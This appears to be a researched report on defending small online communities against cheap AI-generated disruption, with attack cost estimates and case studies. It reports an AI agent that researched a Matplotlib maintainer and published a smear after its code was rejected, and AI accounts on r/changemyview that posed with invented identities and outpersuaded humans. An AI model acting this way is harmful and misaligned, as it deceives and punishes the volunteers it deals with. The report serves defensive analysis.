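# Defending small online communities against cheap AI-generated disruption campaigns

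## What is a disruption campaign, and what has cheap generated text changed?

A disruption campaign is a sustained effort to spoil an online community's discussion, exhaust its moderators or drive its members away, whatever the motive. Small communities are the least able to withstand one. These are the forums, chat servers, subreddits (topic-based boards on Reddit) and volunteer projects where a few unpaid people do all the reviewing and can get through only a limited number of posts a day. A good attack used to take a lot of work, which incidentally protected these communities. Language models, AI systems that write text on request, have removed most of that work, but a volunteer still has to read each post and decide whether it is genuine.

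### How a small community runs

Someone usually founds the community, writes some rules and recruits a few regulars to enforce them. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) explain in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* that each subreddit can add its own rules to Reddit's site-wide policy. An independent forum has only its own rules. A newcomer signs up, often with only an email address, sometimes with a phone number or a short written application. Stricter communities keep the application or the first few posts hidden in a queue until a moderator approves them. After that, members post freely. When a post breaks a rule, another member reports it, and a moderator approves it, removes it or bans the account. Some banned people return under a new account, which is called ban evasion.

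Moderators do all this in very little time. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, obtained the private moderation logs of 126 subreddits, with more than 800,000 actions by over 900 human moderators. The logs show only when each action ended, so they estimated its length from the gap since the same moderator's previous action. Most actions seem to have taken less than a minute, and the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day on them. The busiest tenth of moderators, who were fewer than the subreddits, did 68% of the work, each spending between 3 and 40 minutes a day. All the moderators together logged 1,023 minutes a day, or about eight minutes per subreddit.

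Those figures are minimums, because the logs leave out messages to the moderators and the moderators' arguments with each other over hard cases. The sample includes only subreddits whose moderators had agreed to share or publish their logs. Half had at least 50,000 subscribers, so many of the communities at issue here are smaller. Even so, there seems to be little slack in eight minutes a day. The work also wears people out. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, lists contested decisions, little support from the platform, burnout and turnover among the findings of earlier research.

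### Who attacks, and why

Trolls want a reaction. In the summer of 2023, a moderator of r/changemyview, a debating subreddit, told Lloyd and colleagues that AI "does make trolling easier", because a troll can produce more text and keep it looking reasonable for longer. The moderator did not expect much trouble, since trolls there tended to give themselves away. The models have improved a great deal since then.

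Spammers want people to click links or buy products, so they would rather the community kept its readers. A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency described companies posting promotions as if an ordinary user had been researching a coin. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, a spam account got in with a plausible application written to suit the server. According to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026), Reddit reports that its automated systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day and revoke close to two million inauthentic votes. Reddit has staff and central data for this work that a forum on a rented server doesn't have.

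Other attackers want the community to fail, such as a hostile political group or a former member with a grudge. They aim to exhaust the moderators, and they can do it without posting much. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of manipulation tactics, describes how hostile accounts abuse a site's reporting tools. A moderator has to check each false report.

The newest attackers may have no motive in the ordinary sense. An agent is a language model that also acts by itself, for example by opening accounts and posting. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, closed a code change submitted by an agent called MJ Rathbun. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent then went through Shambaugh's past contributions and published an article accusing him of ego and fear of competition. The operator, the person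 or organisation that runs an account rather than the software that writes its posts, came forward anonymously soon afterwards. He called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither commissioned nor read the article, The Decoder reported. We have only his word for this, but if it is true, asking what the attacker wanted would not have helped a moderator.

Motive matters mainly because it determines how much an attacker will spend. A spammer should stop once the accounts cost more than the links earn. Someone with a grudge has no such break-even point and may stop only when they run out of money or patience.

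Floods of data-collecting crawlers are a different problem from disruption campaigns, because they overload the server without joining the discussion. *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms* (Codega, 2026) reports nearly 200,000 such bots on one tabletop-gaming forum at once.

### One operator, many accounts

Most campaigns need more than one account. A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same operator secretly runs. The operator may type every post, automate everything, or mix the two. Three sockpuppets complaining about a moderator in one thread can look like widespread discontent.

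A Sybil attack means gaining influence in a system by creating many false identities. It works wherever a system counts each account as a separate person, such as in votes, reports or polls. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, trace the idea to the computer scientist John Douceur, who showed that a distributed system without a central authority cannot in general prevent one party from posing as many. A small forum has a central authority in its administrator, but the administrator sees an email address and a network address, neither of which proves that two accounts belong to two people.

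Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the broadest of the terms. It covers accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected, even if none of them is a sockpuppet. For example, twenty real people might agree in a private chat to join a forum separately and all make the same complaint. The term also covers AI swarms, which are groups of agents that coordinate their own posts.

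### Effort as a filter

Despite all these motives, small communities did not go under years ago, partly because low-effort attacks were crude. A spammer would paste the same advertisement five hundred times, and one filter rule would remove every copy. An effective attacker had to read the forum, learn its jokes and old quarrels, write things that members would want to answer, and keep this up for weeks.

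Suppose a person needs five minutes to write a tailored reply of 200 words, and a moderator needs 30 seconds to judge it. (The 30 seconds is an assumption too, but it fits the finding that most logged actions took under a minute.) A thousand replies then take the attacker 83 hours, ten times the moderators' 8.3, and few people would spend that long disrupting a small hobby forum. Members could also take effort as a sign that a writer had something to offer. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video-game subreddit, objected to AI posts as "low effort content", a complaint that makes sense only if people read effort that way.

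Now let a language model do the writing. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 words, so a 200-word reply comes to about 270 tokens of output. The model also needs the thread and some instructions as input, perhaps 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* product page gives the price of a current small model as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. For 1,000 replies that makes:

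Processing 2 million input tokens at $0.10 per million costs $0.20, and generating 0.27 million output tokens at $0.50 per million costs $0.135, for a total of about 34 cents.

The answer does not depend on one company's prices. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember at the same price for prompts of this length. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* listed the previous small model at ten times that price in October 2025. The same calculation gives the following results at other prices.

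| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | $1 / $5 | $3.35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, processed in batches | half price | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, a top model | $8 / $40 | $26.80 |

Willison warns that prices per token are misleading, because models that reason before answering use extra tokens and different models use very different amounts. If each reply took 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the cost would rise from 34 cents to 84 cents. The increase hardly matters, since even the top model costs less than $30 for a job that would have taken a person two working weeks.

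Moderators need as much time as before to review each reply. At 30 seconds each, a thousand replies take 8.3 hours, which is about half the total moderation time that Li and colleagues logged per day across their 126 subreddits. For an average subreddit in that sample, it is two months' worth of moderation. At $20 an hour, the median rate they found for freelance moderators in the United States, the reviewing would cost $167, about 500 times as much as writing the replies.

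Most moderators wait for reports instead of reviewing every post, and a well-written generated reply may never be reported. The 8.3 hours therefore overstates the workload in such a community, but the unreported replies stay up and members spend their evenings arguing with software. Thirty seconds is also probably too short for checking text that somebody already suspects. The moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed relied on clues in style and behaviour that took a long time to check and were often wrong. A stronger objection to the 8.3-hour figure is that defenders can buy the same model at the same price and have it do the first reading. Whether this helps depends on how often the model mistakes a genuine member for a fake.

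### What became cheap, and what did not

Generated text has made it cheap to post many messages, vary them, and keep a false persona active for a long time. A model can word every message differently and fit it to the thread, so the filter rule that once caught five hundred identical advertisements now catches one. A person running a false persona gets bored or busy, or forgets what the persona said in March, while software can keep notes and post every day for a year.

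But an operator needs more than text. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), researchers built a system of language-model personas to draw out scammers on social media. Although the models could write the messages, each persona still needed its own residential proxy (a rented connection that makes traffic appear to come from a household), an email address that the researchers created by hand, and a phone number from a verification service.

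The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) indexes what vendors charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Much of the difference depended on whether the number had a physical SIM card behind it. The American price is small, but it would also buy about 780 generated replies, and better language models do not reduce the price of verifying an account.

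Stricter checks cost the operator more. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) models an attack on Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which users rate each other's corrections to posts. X requires raters to have a phone number from a trusted carrier, which in the model costs about $3 per account per month on cheap prepaid plans. A hundred accounts would therefore cost about $300 a month, and the cost of generating text would be negligible by comparison.

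That figure assumes that the operator buys a separate phone number for every account, but one number can sometimes serve several. Suppose a number costs K and can serve up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that can't be shared. Then g accounts cost g(K + c) with separate numbers and K × ⌈g/m⌉ + gc with shared ones, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If K is $3, c is 10 cents and m is five, a hundred accounts cost $310 with separate numbers and $70 with shared ones, so a defender who budgets on the first figure overestimates the attacker's costs more than fourfold. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues found overestimates of between 1.6 and 4.3 times.

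Needing more network addresses can also make an attack more expensive. The anonymity network Tor limits how many relays, the servers that pass its traffic along, can share one address. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to eight. In a research model, this cut the cost of one kind of attack by 8% to 72%, depending on the price of an address relative to a relay.

The cost of gaining standing among members is the hardest of the three to estimate. Cheap generated text can help an operator gain some of it. A moderator of r/news described an attempt to sway a discussion with accounts that had first built up karma, Reddit's reputation points, through automated commenting. But text can't make an account older or replace the word of a member who has met the applicant. A six-month account history still takes six months to build, although an operator can wait on a hundred accounts about as easily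 as on one.

A defence should be judged by what it demands of the operator and, equally, by what it demands of an honest newcomer. A filter for repeated wording forces the operator to vary the text, which is now nearly free. A ban forces the operator to replace one account, which may cost 26 cents, or next to nothing on a forum that asks only for an email address. Requiring a member to vouch for each newcomer forces the operator to gain standing in the community. Requiring a more expensive kind of phone number can backfire, because a genuine member with one account pays the whole increase, while an operator with five accounts on each number pays a fifth of it per account. According to Maleki and colleagues, a low enough limit on how many accounts may share a number removes the attacker's saving without changing the price for a person with one account.

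## What have AI-driven attacks on communities looked like so far?

Four attacks between late 2024 and early 2026 left enough evidence to reconstruct how they worked. A spammer wrote custom applications to join small Mastodon servers, a university team secretly ran accounts in a subreddit, automated accounts overran the relaunched news site Digg, and an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The Mastodon servers and the programming project are small communities. The subreddit had volunteer moderators but almost four million members, and Digg was a company with paid staff, so those two cases apply only partly to a hobby forum.

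### Tailored applications to woof.group

Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer who blogs as aphyr, helps run woof.group, a Mastodon server for about 600 queer people in the leather scene. To join, people write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to the scene, which takes an honest newcomer a minute. This keeps the server on topic and shows that applicants can read instructions, which helps when a moderator later has to talk to them. It also limited spam to a handful of accounts in almost six years, presumably because few spammers would study such a small server before applying.

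In 2025 an application arrived under the username "mrfr". It named particular kinks and mentioned consent and power exchange. Kingsbury thought it slightly odd that the applicant wrote "I'm a queer person", where most people would be more specific, and he found the prose a little too smooth. But some applications from real people read the same way, so he approved the account. A few hours later it posted a blurb about graphene batteries with a link to Market Research Future (MRFR), a company that sells industry reports.

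The same applicant, mrfr, had also applied to other servers. On loud.computer, which had seven users, it claimed to love experimental art and weird online creativity. On ni.hil.ist, it wrote about irony and existential reflection, and the moderators rejected it. Other mrfr accounts posed as a car enthusiast and as a fan of green building in the Washington area.

Kingsbury suspects that the company, or a marketing firm working for it, ran software that read each server's description, wrote an application to match and then posted links. He called the company but had not heard back when he wrote, and neither the operator nor the use of a language model is confirmed. He argues that a human writer would cost more than links on such small, well-moderated sites could earn. He also points out that one account described a report on the interior design market as if it offered decorating tips, though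 a careless freelancer could have made the same mistake. The seven-user server is better evidence, since it would make little sense to pay a writer to reach seven people.

Kingsbury considers the attack both sophisticated and naive. Language software from seven years earlier could not have written the applications, and moderators cannot reliably reject them without also rejecting real people who are looking for a community. The rest of the attack was naive. The operator used one username everywhere, so administrators chatting informally soon found that they had the same visitor. Every account linked to the same website. The accounts connected from network addresses in India, where woof.group has few members, and they began advertising immediately instead of first passing as members.

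An operator could fix the username, the link and the network address in an afternoon. Passing as a member takes longer, but Kingsbury thought models could already do it. He doubted that any moderator could distinguish a real member with a passion for battery technology from software that posts about kink one day and batteries the next.

The application question failed at woof.group and worked at ni.hil.ist, and the advertising exposed the campaign. That is a poor record, because an attack like this doesn't have to succeed often. If the software reads 2,000 tokens of a server's description and writes 70 tokens, or about 50 words, each application costs about 0.024 cents at Claude Haiku 5.5's prices. If moderators accept one application in a hundred, each accepted account costs the operator about 2.4 cents in generated text, and the moderators spend 50 minutes reading applications at 30 seconds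 each. The operator also needs email and network addresses, which probably cost more than the text.

Kingsbury concluded that woof.group and many forums like it would become untenable, perhaps in five or ten years. This is one administrator's forecast. The campaign he had dealt with was easy to spot once it started posting, and he based his forecast on improvements its operator could easily have made.

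### The secret experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Researchers can therefore use deltas to measure persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts there to see how many deltas they could win. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unpublished draft without authors' names, reports the results.

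The system first skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three treatments. Under the "generic" treatment, the models received only the post. Under "personalization", a separate model used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and the models used those guesses in the reply. For "community aligned" replies, the team used a model it had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

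In each case the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model compared them in a knockout tournament until one was left. A member of the team read each comment to check that it was harmless. The account posted it after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes, so that it didn't appear suspiciously fast.

At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, generating sixteen drafts for each reply costs only about $5.40 per thousand replies, before the cost of judging the drafts. The human check was also light work, requiring about 15 hours of reading over the four-month experiment if each comment took 30 seconds.

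The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the moderators later released, although it says the experiment used 34 accounts. The team wrote its draft, which covers replies to 1,061 posts, while the experiment was still running, and this may explain part of the mismatch. On the highest count, the accounts averaged about 52 comments each in four months, or three a week. Many human members post more than that, so the volume alone would not have made a moderator suspicious.

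The draft gives these success rates:

| Treatment | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the poster caused much of the later outrage but made little measurable difference, since the intervals for the personalized and generic replies overlap almost completely. Replies that imitated the community's past successes seem to have done worse than either. An operator who wanted to win arguments there could apparently have given an ordinary model the post, without any profiling or imitation.

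The comparison with human members is less reliable. The team dropped every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061, and the draft paper has no analysis of whether the missing 55% were different. The human figure of 3% covers direct replies of every quality, while the AI figure covers only the best of 16 candidate replies. That difference can't fully explain the AI's advantage, because the personalized replies also did better than 98% of the subreddit's experts, people who had each earned at least 30 deltas before the experiment.

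Willison raises a more serious problem in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. He suggests that the experiment may only have shown that debaters who can invent a life story beat those who can't. The team's planned instructions barred the models from lying about facts but let them make up a persona with past experiences. The accounts posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

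Jaidka and Ahmed measured this. They had a language model label every comment, and checked its labels against those of two people on the hardest categories. About 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity or experience, 75% appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and 93% disagreed with the poster or corrected them. In earlier studies of the same subreddit, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. Those studies used other threads, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Willison's explanation. That explanation doesn't make the threat to moderators any smaller, because a hostile operator can also invent life stories.

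A more recent experiment suggests that hidden persuasion is usually much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave some participants a chatbot that secretly argued against their position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as far.

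The results don't necessarily conflict. The posters on r/changemyview had asked for someone to argue with them, and the accounts did so openly, hiding only that software wrote the arguments. A delta also records only what a poster conceded in a thread that day, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Taking the evidence together, an operator who tries to shift a hobby forum's politics by stealth will probably have little effect. Someone who wants to waste its members' time only needs to post replies that people will answer, and the Zurich accounts drew plenty of answers and collected more than 10,000 points of karma.

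The subreddit's defences did badly. It banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers knowingly broke the rule. According to the draft, no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written the accounts' comments. Two years earlier, one of the subreddit's moderators had expected little trouble from AI trolls because trolls there tended to give themselves away.

Reddit did somewhat better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, although the order of events is unclear. Nobody has explained how Reddit found those 21 or why it missed the other 13. If it used technical signals such as shared network addresses, the quality of the writing played no part in the detection. Reddit missed more than a third of the accounts despite having central data on all of them, and an independent forum has far less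 data.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and informed the members on April 26. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the team apologised for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The profiling model's instructions also falsely stated that the users had consented.

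After the disclosure, Reddit banned the remaining accounts and prepared legal demands, the university formally warned the project's leader, and the team decided not to publish. All this was possible because the operator was a university team that had disclosed what it did, so moderators had an employer to complain to, which they wouldn't have with an anonymous operator.

The experiment may have hurt the subreddit in a way that bans could not repair. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't debating bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Her questions don't measure the damage. The case is unusual because the accounts were active for four months without visibly disrupting anything, and the trouble started when members learned about them.

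### Digg's two-month beta

Digg began in 2004 as a site where users submit links and vote on what everyone sees. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 with Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. TechSpot (2026) reports that the public beta opened on January 14, 2026 and closed two months later.

Digg's owners had expected fake accounts. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, they planned to combine several signs that a user was genuine. For some communities, they might have asked people to prove they owned a product before discussing it.

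Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote in *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026) that spammers noticed at once that Google still gave weight to links from Digg's old domain, so a link there could lift a page in search results. Within hours, staff were dealing with what Mezzell called "sophisticated AI agents and automated accounts". They banned tens of thousands of accounts, built their own tools and brought in outside vendors' standard products. "None of it was enough," he wrote. The company could no longer tell whether votes and comments on its site came from people.

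Votes are harder to defend than comments. A moderator can judge a suspicious comment by reading it, but a vote has no content, so the only evidence is the behaviour of the account that cast it. Faking votes also requires no writing, and people were carrying out Sybil attacks like the one on Digg's votes long before language models. The models make it easier to keep each account looking active between votes.

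Digg is the only one of the four cases in which a community closed, and Mezzell's explanation deserves some caution. He did not say what share of accounts or votes were fake, or how many real users his staff banned by mistake. He also did not explain how they distinguished AI agents from the simple scripts that have always been a problem on such sites.

He also said Digg was closing because it had underestimated how loyal people are to the communities they already have, and that competing with established sites was "a race we were never going to win". Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) also reports both the bots and the failure to find a market. A company has an obvious reason to prefer the bot explanation.

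The two causes probably made each other worse. On a site with a million genuine votes a day, 10,000 fake ones would barely show, but on a site with 5,000 they would outnumber the real ones two to one. A new site also has few regulars whose behaviour the staff know well. An old hobby forum is better off, since its moderators may have known the most active members for years. But it may share Digg's other weakness, because an old domain that many sites link to is valuable to a spammer even if hardly anyone visits.

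Digg cut its team to a small core after the closure, and Rose returned full time. By May 2026 the site was back as an AI news aggregator, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. It follows 1,000 researchers, investors and media figures, whom it chose using their connections on X. Rose, who had replaced Mezzell as chief executive, didn't explain how the new site keeps bots out. If its selection depends on those 1,000 people, new fake accounts have nothing to vote on. That would prevent vote manipulation by giving up open voting, which a discussion forum can't easily do.

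### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, which gets about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026 they were struggling to review a surge of poor contributions produced with coding agents. They had begun requiring a human to take responsibility for any new code and be able to show that they understand it. Scott Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes closing MJ Rathbun's change that February as routine.

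The agent then wrote a roughly 1,100-word article about him. It had searched the web for personal information about him, and it mixed his real record as a contributor with invented details. The article appeared on the agent's own website, which Matplotlib's moderators did not control.

The account openly identified itself as an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers, but it was unclear whether a person had ordered the attack. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh set out the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code. The account had worked for 59 hours without a break, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, at regular intervals day and night. It published the article eight hours in. Such continuous activity is good evidence that software was doing the routine work, but a person could still have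 sent it a single instruction before the article went up.

The operator came forward about six days after the article and explained how he had set up the agent. According to The Shamblog, he had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, check for replies by itself, and blog about its work so that he could read the blog instead of its messages. He ran it on an isolated virtual machine and switched between several companies' models so that no single provider could see everything it was doing. When it told him about comments on its code, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the article drew complaints, he told it to act more professionally. He did not explain why he then left it running for days.

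He also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said he didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

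Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction. He noted that it had researched and written long posts faster than a person could, that its style was unlike the operator's, and that it later apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd behaviour for a troll. He estimated a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack. The operator is anonymous, his account may be invented, there are no logs beyond the public ones, and he could have messaged the agent at any point. Shambaugh gave a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

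These estimates come from one man, who was himself the target, but he published his data and argued the other side fairly. Outsiders can't make much better estimates without the operator's private logs.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the attack. If he did, anyone with a grudge can now easily research and smear a moderator. If he didn't, a moderator can provoke an attack from an account whose operator isn't paying attention. The second possibility is a problem for any defence that relies on deterrence, because a warning or a ban has no effect on an operator who never reads about it.

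The project's rule kept the code out, but it couldn't affect an article on somebody else's website. Banning the account wouldn't have removed the article either, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account so that the public could see what had happened.

Shambaugh's preparation did more to limit the harm. He recognised the author as an agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessed person was after him. He had already had his details removed from data brokers' lists, and he could spend hours that day writing a reply. He doubted that the next thousand targets would be as prepared. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked him to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive.

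One article is far from a campaign, but it punished a volunteer for an ordinary moderating decision. The possibility of more such articles makes every later rejection a little riskier for the person who makes it.

### How much has anyone documented?

These cases consist of spam at woof.group, spam and vote manipulation at Digg, an experiment at r/changemyview, and a single act of retaliation at Matplotlib. In none of them did an operator spend weeks trying to make a community fail.

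Researchers were short of examples too. On November 14, 2026, J. Nathan Matias, a Cornell researcher who works with online communities, asked on Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them (Matias, 2026). He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common. He linked to Shambaugh's example, which was by then nine months old.

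There are scattered reports of worse attacks. A reader commenting on The Shamblog wrote that she had deleted a social media page after a stalker targeted her with 300 bots programmed with her personal information. Nobody has confirmed her account, and it concerns a personal page, but a similar attack on a community would overwhelm two or three volunteers.

AI-driven campaigns against small communities may be rare, since wrecking a hobby forum earns nothing. The tools are also new: Shambaugh wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous agents had started appearing only in the previous few weeks. A person with a grudge may still find it easier to attack a community without AI.

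Such attacks may also be happening without anyone finding out. Spam has to be visible because it only works if someone clicks the link, and the mrfr accounts gave themselves away within hours. Hostile accounts don't have to advertise anything. The Zurich accounts posted for four months, and the moderators learned of them when the people responsible confessed. MJ Rathbun announced that it was an agent. If an operator varied the usernames, posted no links and confessed nothing, a forum's members might conclude only that people had become quarrelsome and the moderators unpopular. If the forum then closed, the closure probably wouldn't make the news the way Digg's did.

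The record is therefore too thin to show how common these campaigns are, but it is better evidence of what an operator can already do. Software can probably answer a sign-up question well enough to be admitted, as at woof.group. A few dozen accounts can take part in a community for months without its members objecting, and the Zurich team did this with 2024 models, which are far weaker than today's. An agent can research a moderator and publish an attack within hours. In no documented case has anyone combined all of these against one small forum, but forecasts of coordinated AI swarms assume that somebody will.

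## Does ignoring trolls still work?

"Don't feed the trolls" is probably the best-known advice about disruption online. It also takes the least effort to follow, because members only have to leave a provocation unanswered. Nearly all the evidence for and against it concerns people who wrote their insults without AI, often on sites much larger than a hobby forum.

### Why silence should work

Ignoring trolls is supposed to work because they post to upset people. An angry reply is their reward, and without it they should get bored and stop. Social Media Ethics Automation's online textbook chapter *Responding to trolls?* quotes the trolling community's own "Rules of the Internet", which warn that arguing with trolls "means that they win".

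Craker and March (2016), in *The dark side of Facebook®*, tried to measure the reward. They gave 396 adults, three-quarters of them women, a questionnaire about their personality, their trolling on Facebook and their "negative social potency", the pleasure a person takes in upsetting others, as shown by agreement with statements such as "I enjoy making someone angry". Sadism and psychopathy predicted trolling, but negative social potency predicted it far more strongly. In The Conversation, March concluded that the old adage holds and that trolls who get no angry reaction will "probably leave you alone".

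That doesn't follow from the data. Nobody in the study ignored anyone, so the results can't show what trolls do when they get no reply. The link between motive and behaviour may also be partly circular, since admitting to enjoying other people's anger is close to admitting to trolling. The study does support the idea that many trolls want a reaction.

A troll who wants a reaction may not leave when one community goes quiet. The textbook chapter cites the essayist Film Crit Hulk, who argues that persistent harassers usually keep pushing until they get the response they want. Other trolls have an audience elsewhere. *A clown in an empty circus* (University of Sussex, 2022) is based on interviews with trolls and 330 hours of observing trolling. One of the trolls targeted other players in live-streamed games and drew up to 1.5 million views for his videos, so he would still have had viewers if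 his victims had stayed silent.

### Ignoring and answering compared

The most quoted figures come from the chapter *Responses to Online Harassment* in Pew Research Center's *Online Harassment* (2014). Of people who had been harassed online, 60% ignored the most recent incident, and 83% of them thought this made things better. The other 40% responded, and 75% of them thought it helped.

The small gap in Pew's results doesn't show that ignoring works better, because the two groups weren't dealing with the same problem. People with a history of severe harassment, such as threats or stalking, were much more likely to act. For example, 62% of responders with that history had blocked the harasser, compared with 27% of responders who had experienced only milder kinds. Suppose that 90% of mild incidents and 60% of severe ones end well whatever the target does. If 77% of the ignored incidents were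 mild, but only 50% of the incidents that drew a response, then 83% of the ignorers and 75% of the responders would report success. Those figures match Pew's, even though the choice makes no difference in this invented example.

Pew also defined "responding" broadly. Only 47% of the responders had confronted the harasser online, while 44% had unfriended or blocked someone and 22% had reported the person to the site. Pew counted silently blocking a harasser as a response, even though it arguably follows the advice not to feed trolls.

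*Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test. Between November 2019 and April 2020, the researchers identified 26,298 Reddit users who had just insulted someone and randomly assigned 2,955 of them to receive one reply from a bot. The rest got no bot reply. The researchers had written 35 replies, ranging from "Hey man, do you need a hug?" to "stop fighting in here".

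In the following week, the two groups were about equally likely to insult someone again. The replies seem to have reduced insults only among people who had posted a lot of them before, and even those people may just have commented less. The paper's abstract overstates these results when it calls automated replies effective. The study doesn't show that silence works better either, because other users could still answer the people whom the bots left alone. It tested only the effect of adding one polite stranger to the conversation, which made little difference.

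USC Viterbi's *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* (2024) describes research in which polite replies to users of hate subreddits also had little or no effect on how much those users took part. Hostile replies made them about 10% more likely to leave, but one of the researchers advised against the tactic because it makes the site more hostile overall. These users were in their own communities, unlike a troll in someone else's forum.

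Answering people has had better results when they can feel embarrassed. Science News' *Sometimes it's best to feed the trolls* describes an experiment by the makers of the online game League of Legends, who sent banned players a card showing the evidence against them. Some players posted their cards, and other players told them what they had done wrong. More than 70% of those who got a card never offended again. The article gives no comparison group, so some might have behaved better without the card. The company's data suggested that about half of the toxic messages came from ordinary players having a bad day.

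### What happens to everyone else

The best evidence for ignoring trolls comes from research on votes. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied 42 million comments on four news sites. It used a model of text quality to find pairs of users with similar histories who had written equally good comments, but where readers had upvoted one comment and downvoted the other. The downvoted users wrote worse in their next three posts and posted about 30% more often than before. Upvoted users posted 20% more often, while users who got no feedback posted 15% less often. The paper suggested ignoring bad behaviour altogether.

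A downvote isn't a written reply, so the finding applies to arguments only by analogy. The 15% also has a drawback, because users who got no feedback were the most likely to leave, and they included people the sites would have wanted to keep. An honest newcomer whose first post gets no answer can't tell whether they are being ignored as a suspected troll.

When members ignore a post, everyone else can still read it. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested how reading such posts affects ordinary people. They recruited 667 online workers, gave half of them an easy quiz and half a nearly impossible one to spoil their mood, and then asked everyone to comment on a political article. The first three comments under the article were insulting for some participants and mild for others. Two people then judged whether each participant's comments were trolling, without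 knowing which group the comments came from.

After an easy quiz and mild comments, 35% of the participants' posts were trolling. Either a bad mood or insulting comments raised this to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. The baseline is high because the researchers counted irrelevant and sarcastic posts as trolling and required everyone to comment. But these rules applied to every group, so the increase is good evidence that a few visible insults make other people behave worse.

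The same researchers found a similar pattern in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. When readers had flagged a discussion's first post as abusive, they also flagged 3.1% of the later posts by other people with clean records, compared with 1.7% in similar discussions. When they had flagged all of the first three posts, the figure was 7.1%. Because some articles make people angrier than others, the researchers also compared threads under the same article. Readers again flagged more of the replies beneath a flagged comment (9.6% against 5.9%).

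So early posts matter, and software can post early every time. At the 34 cents per thousand replies worked out earlier, generating the text for the first three comments under 300 discussions would cost about 30 cents. Even if members ignored all 900 comments, newcomers would still read them first.

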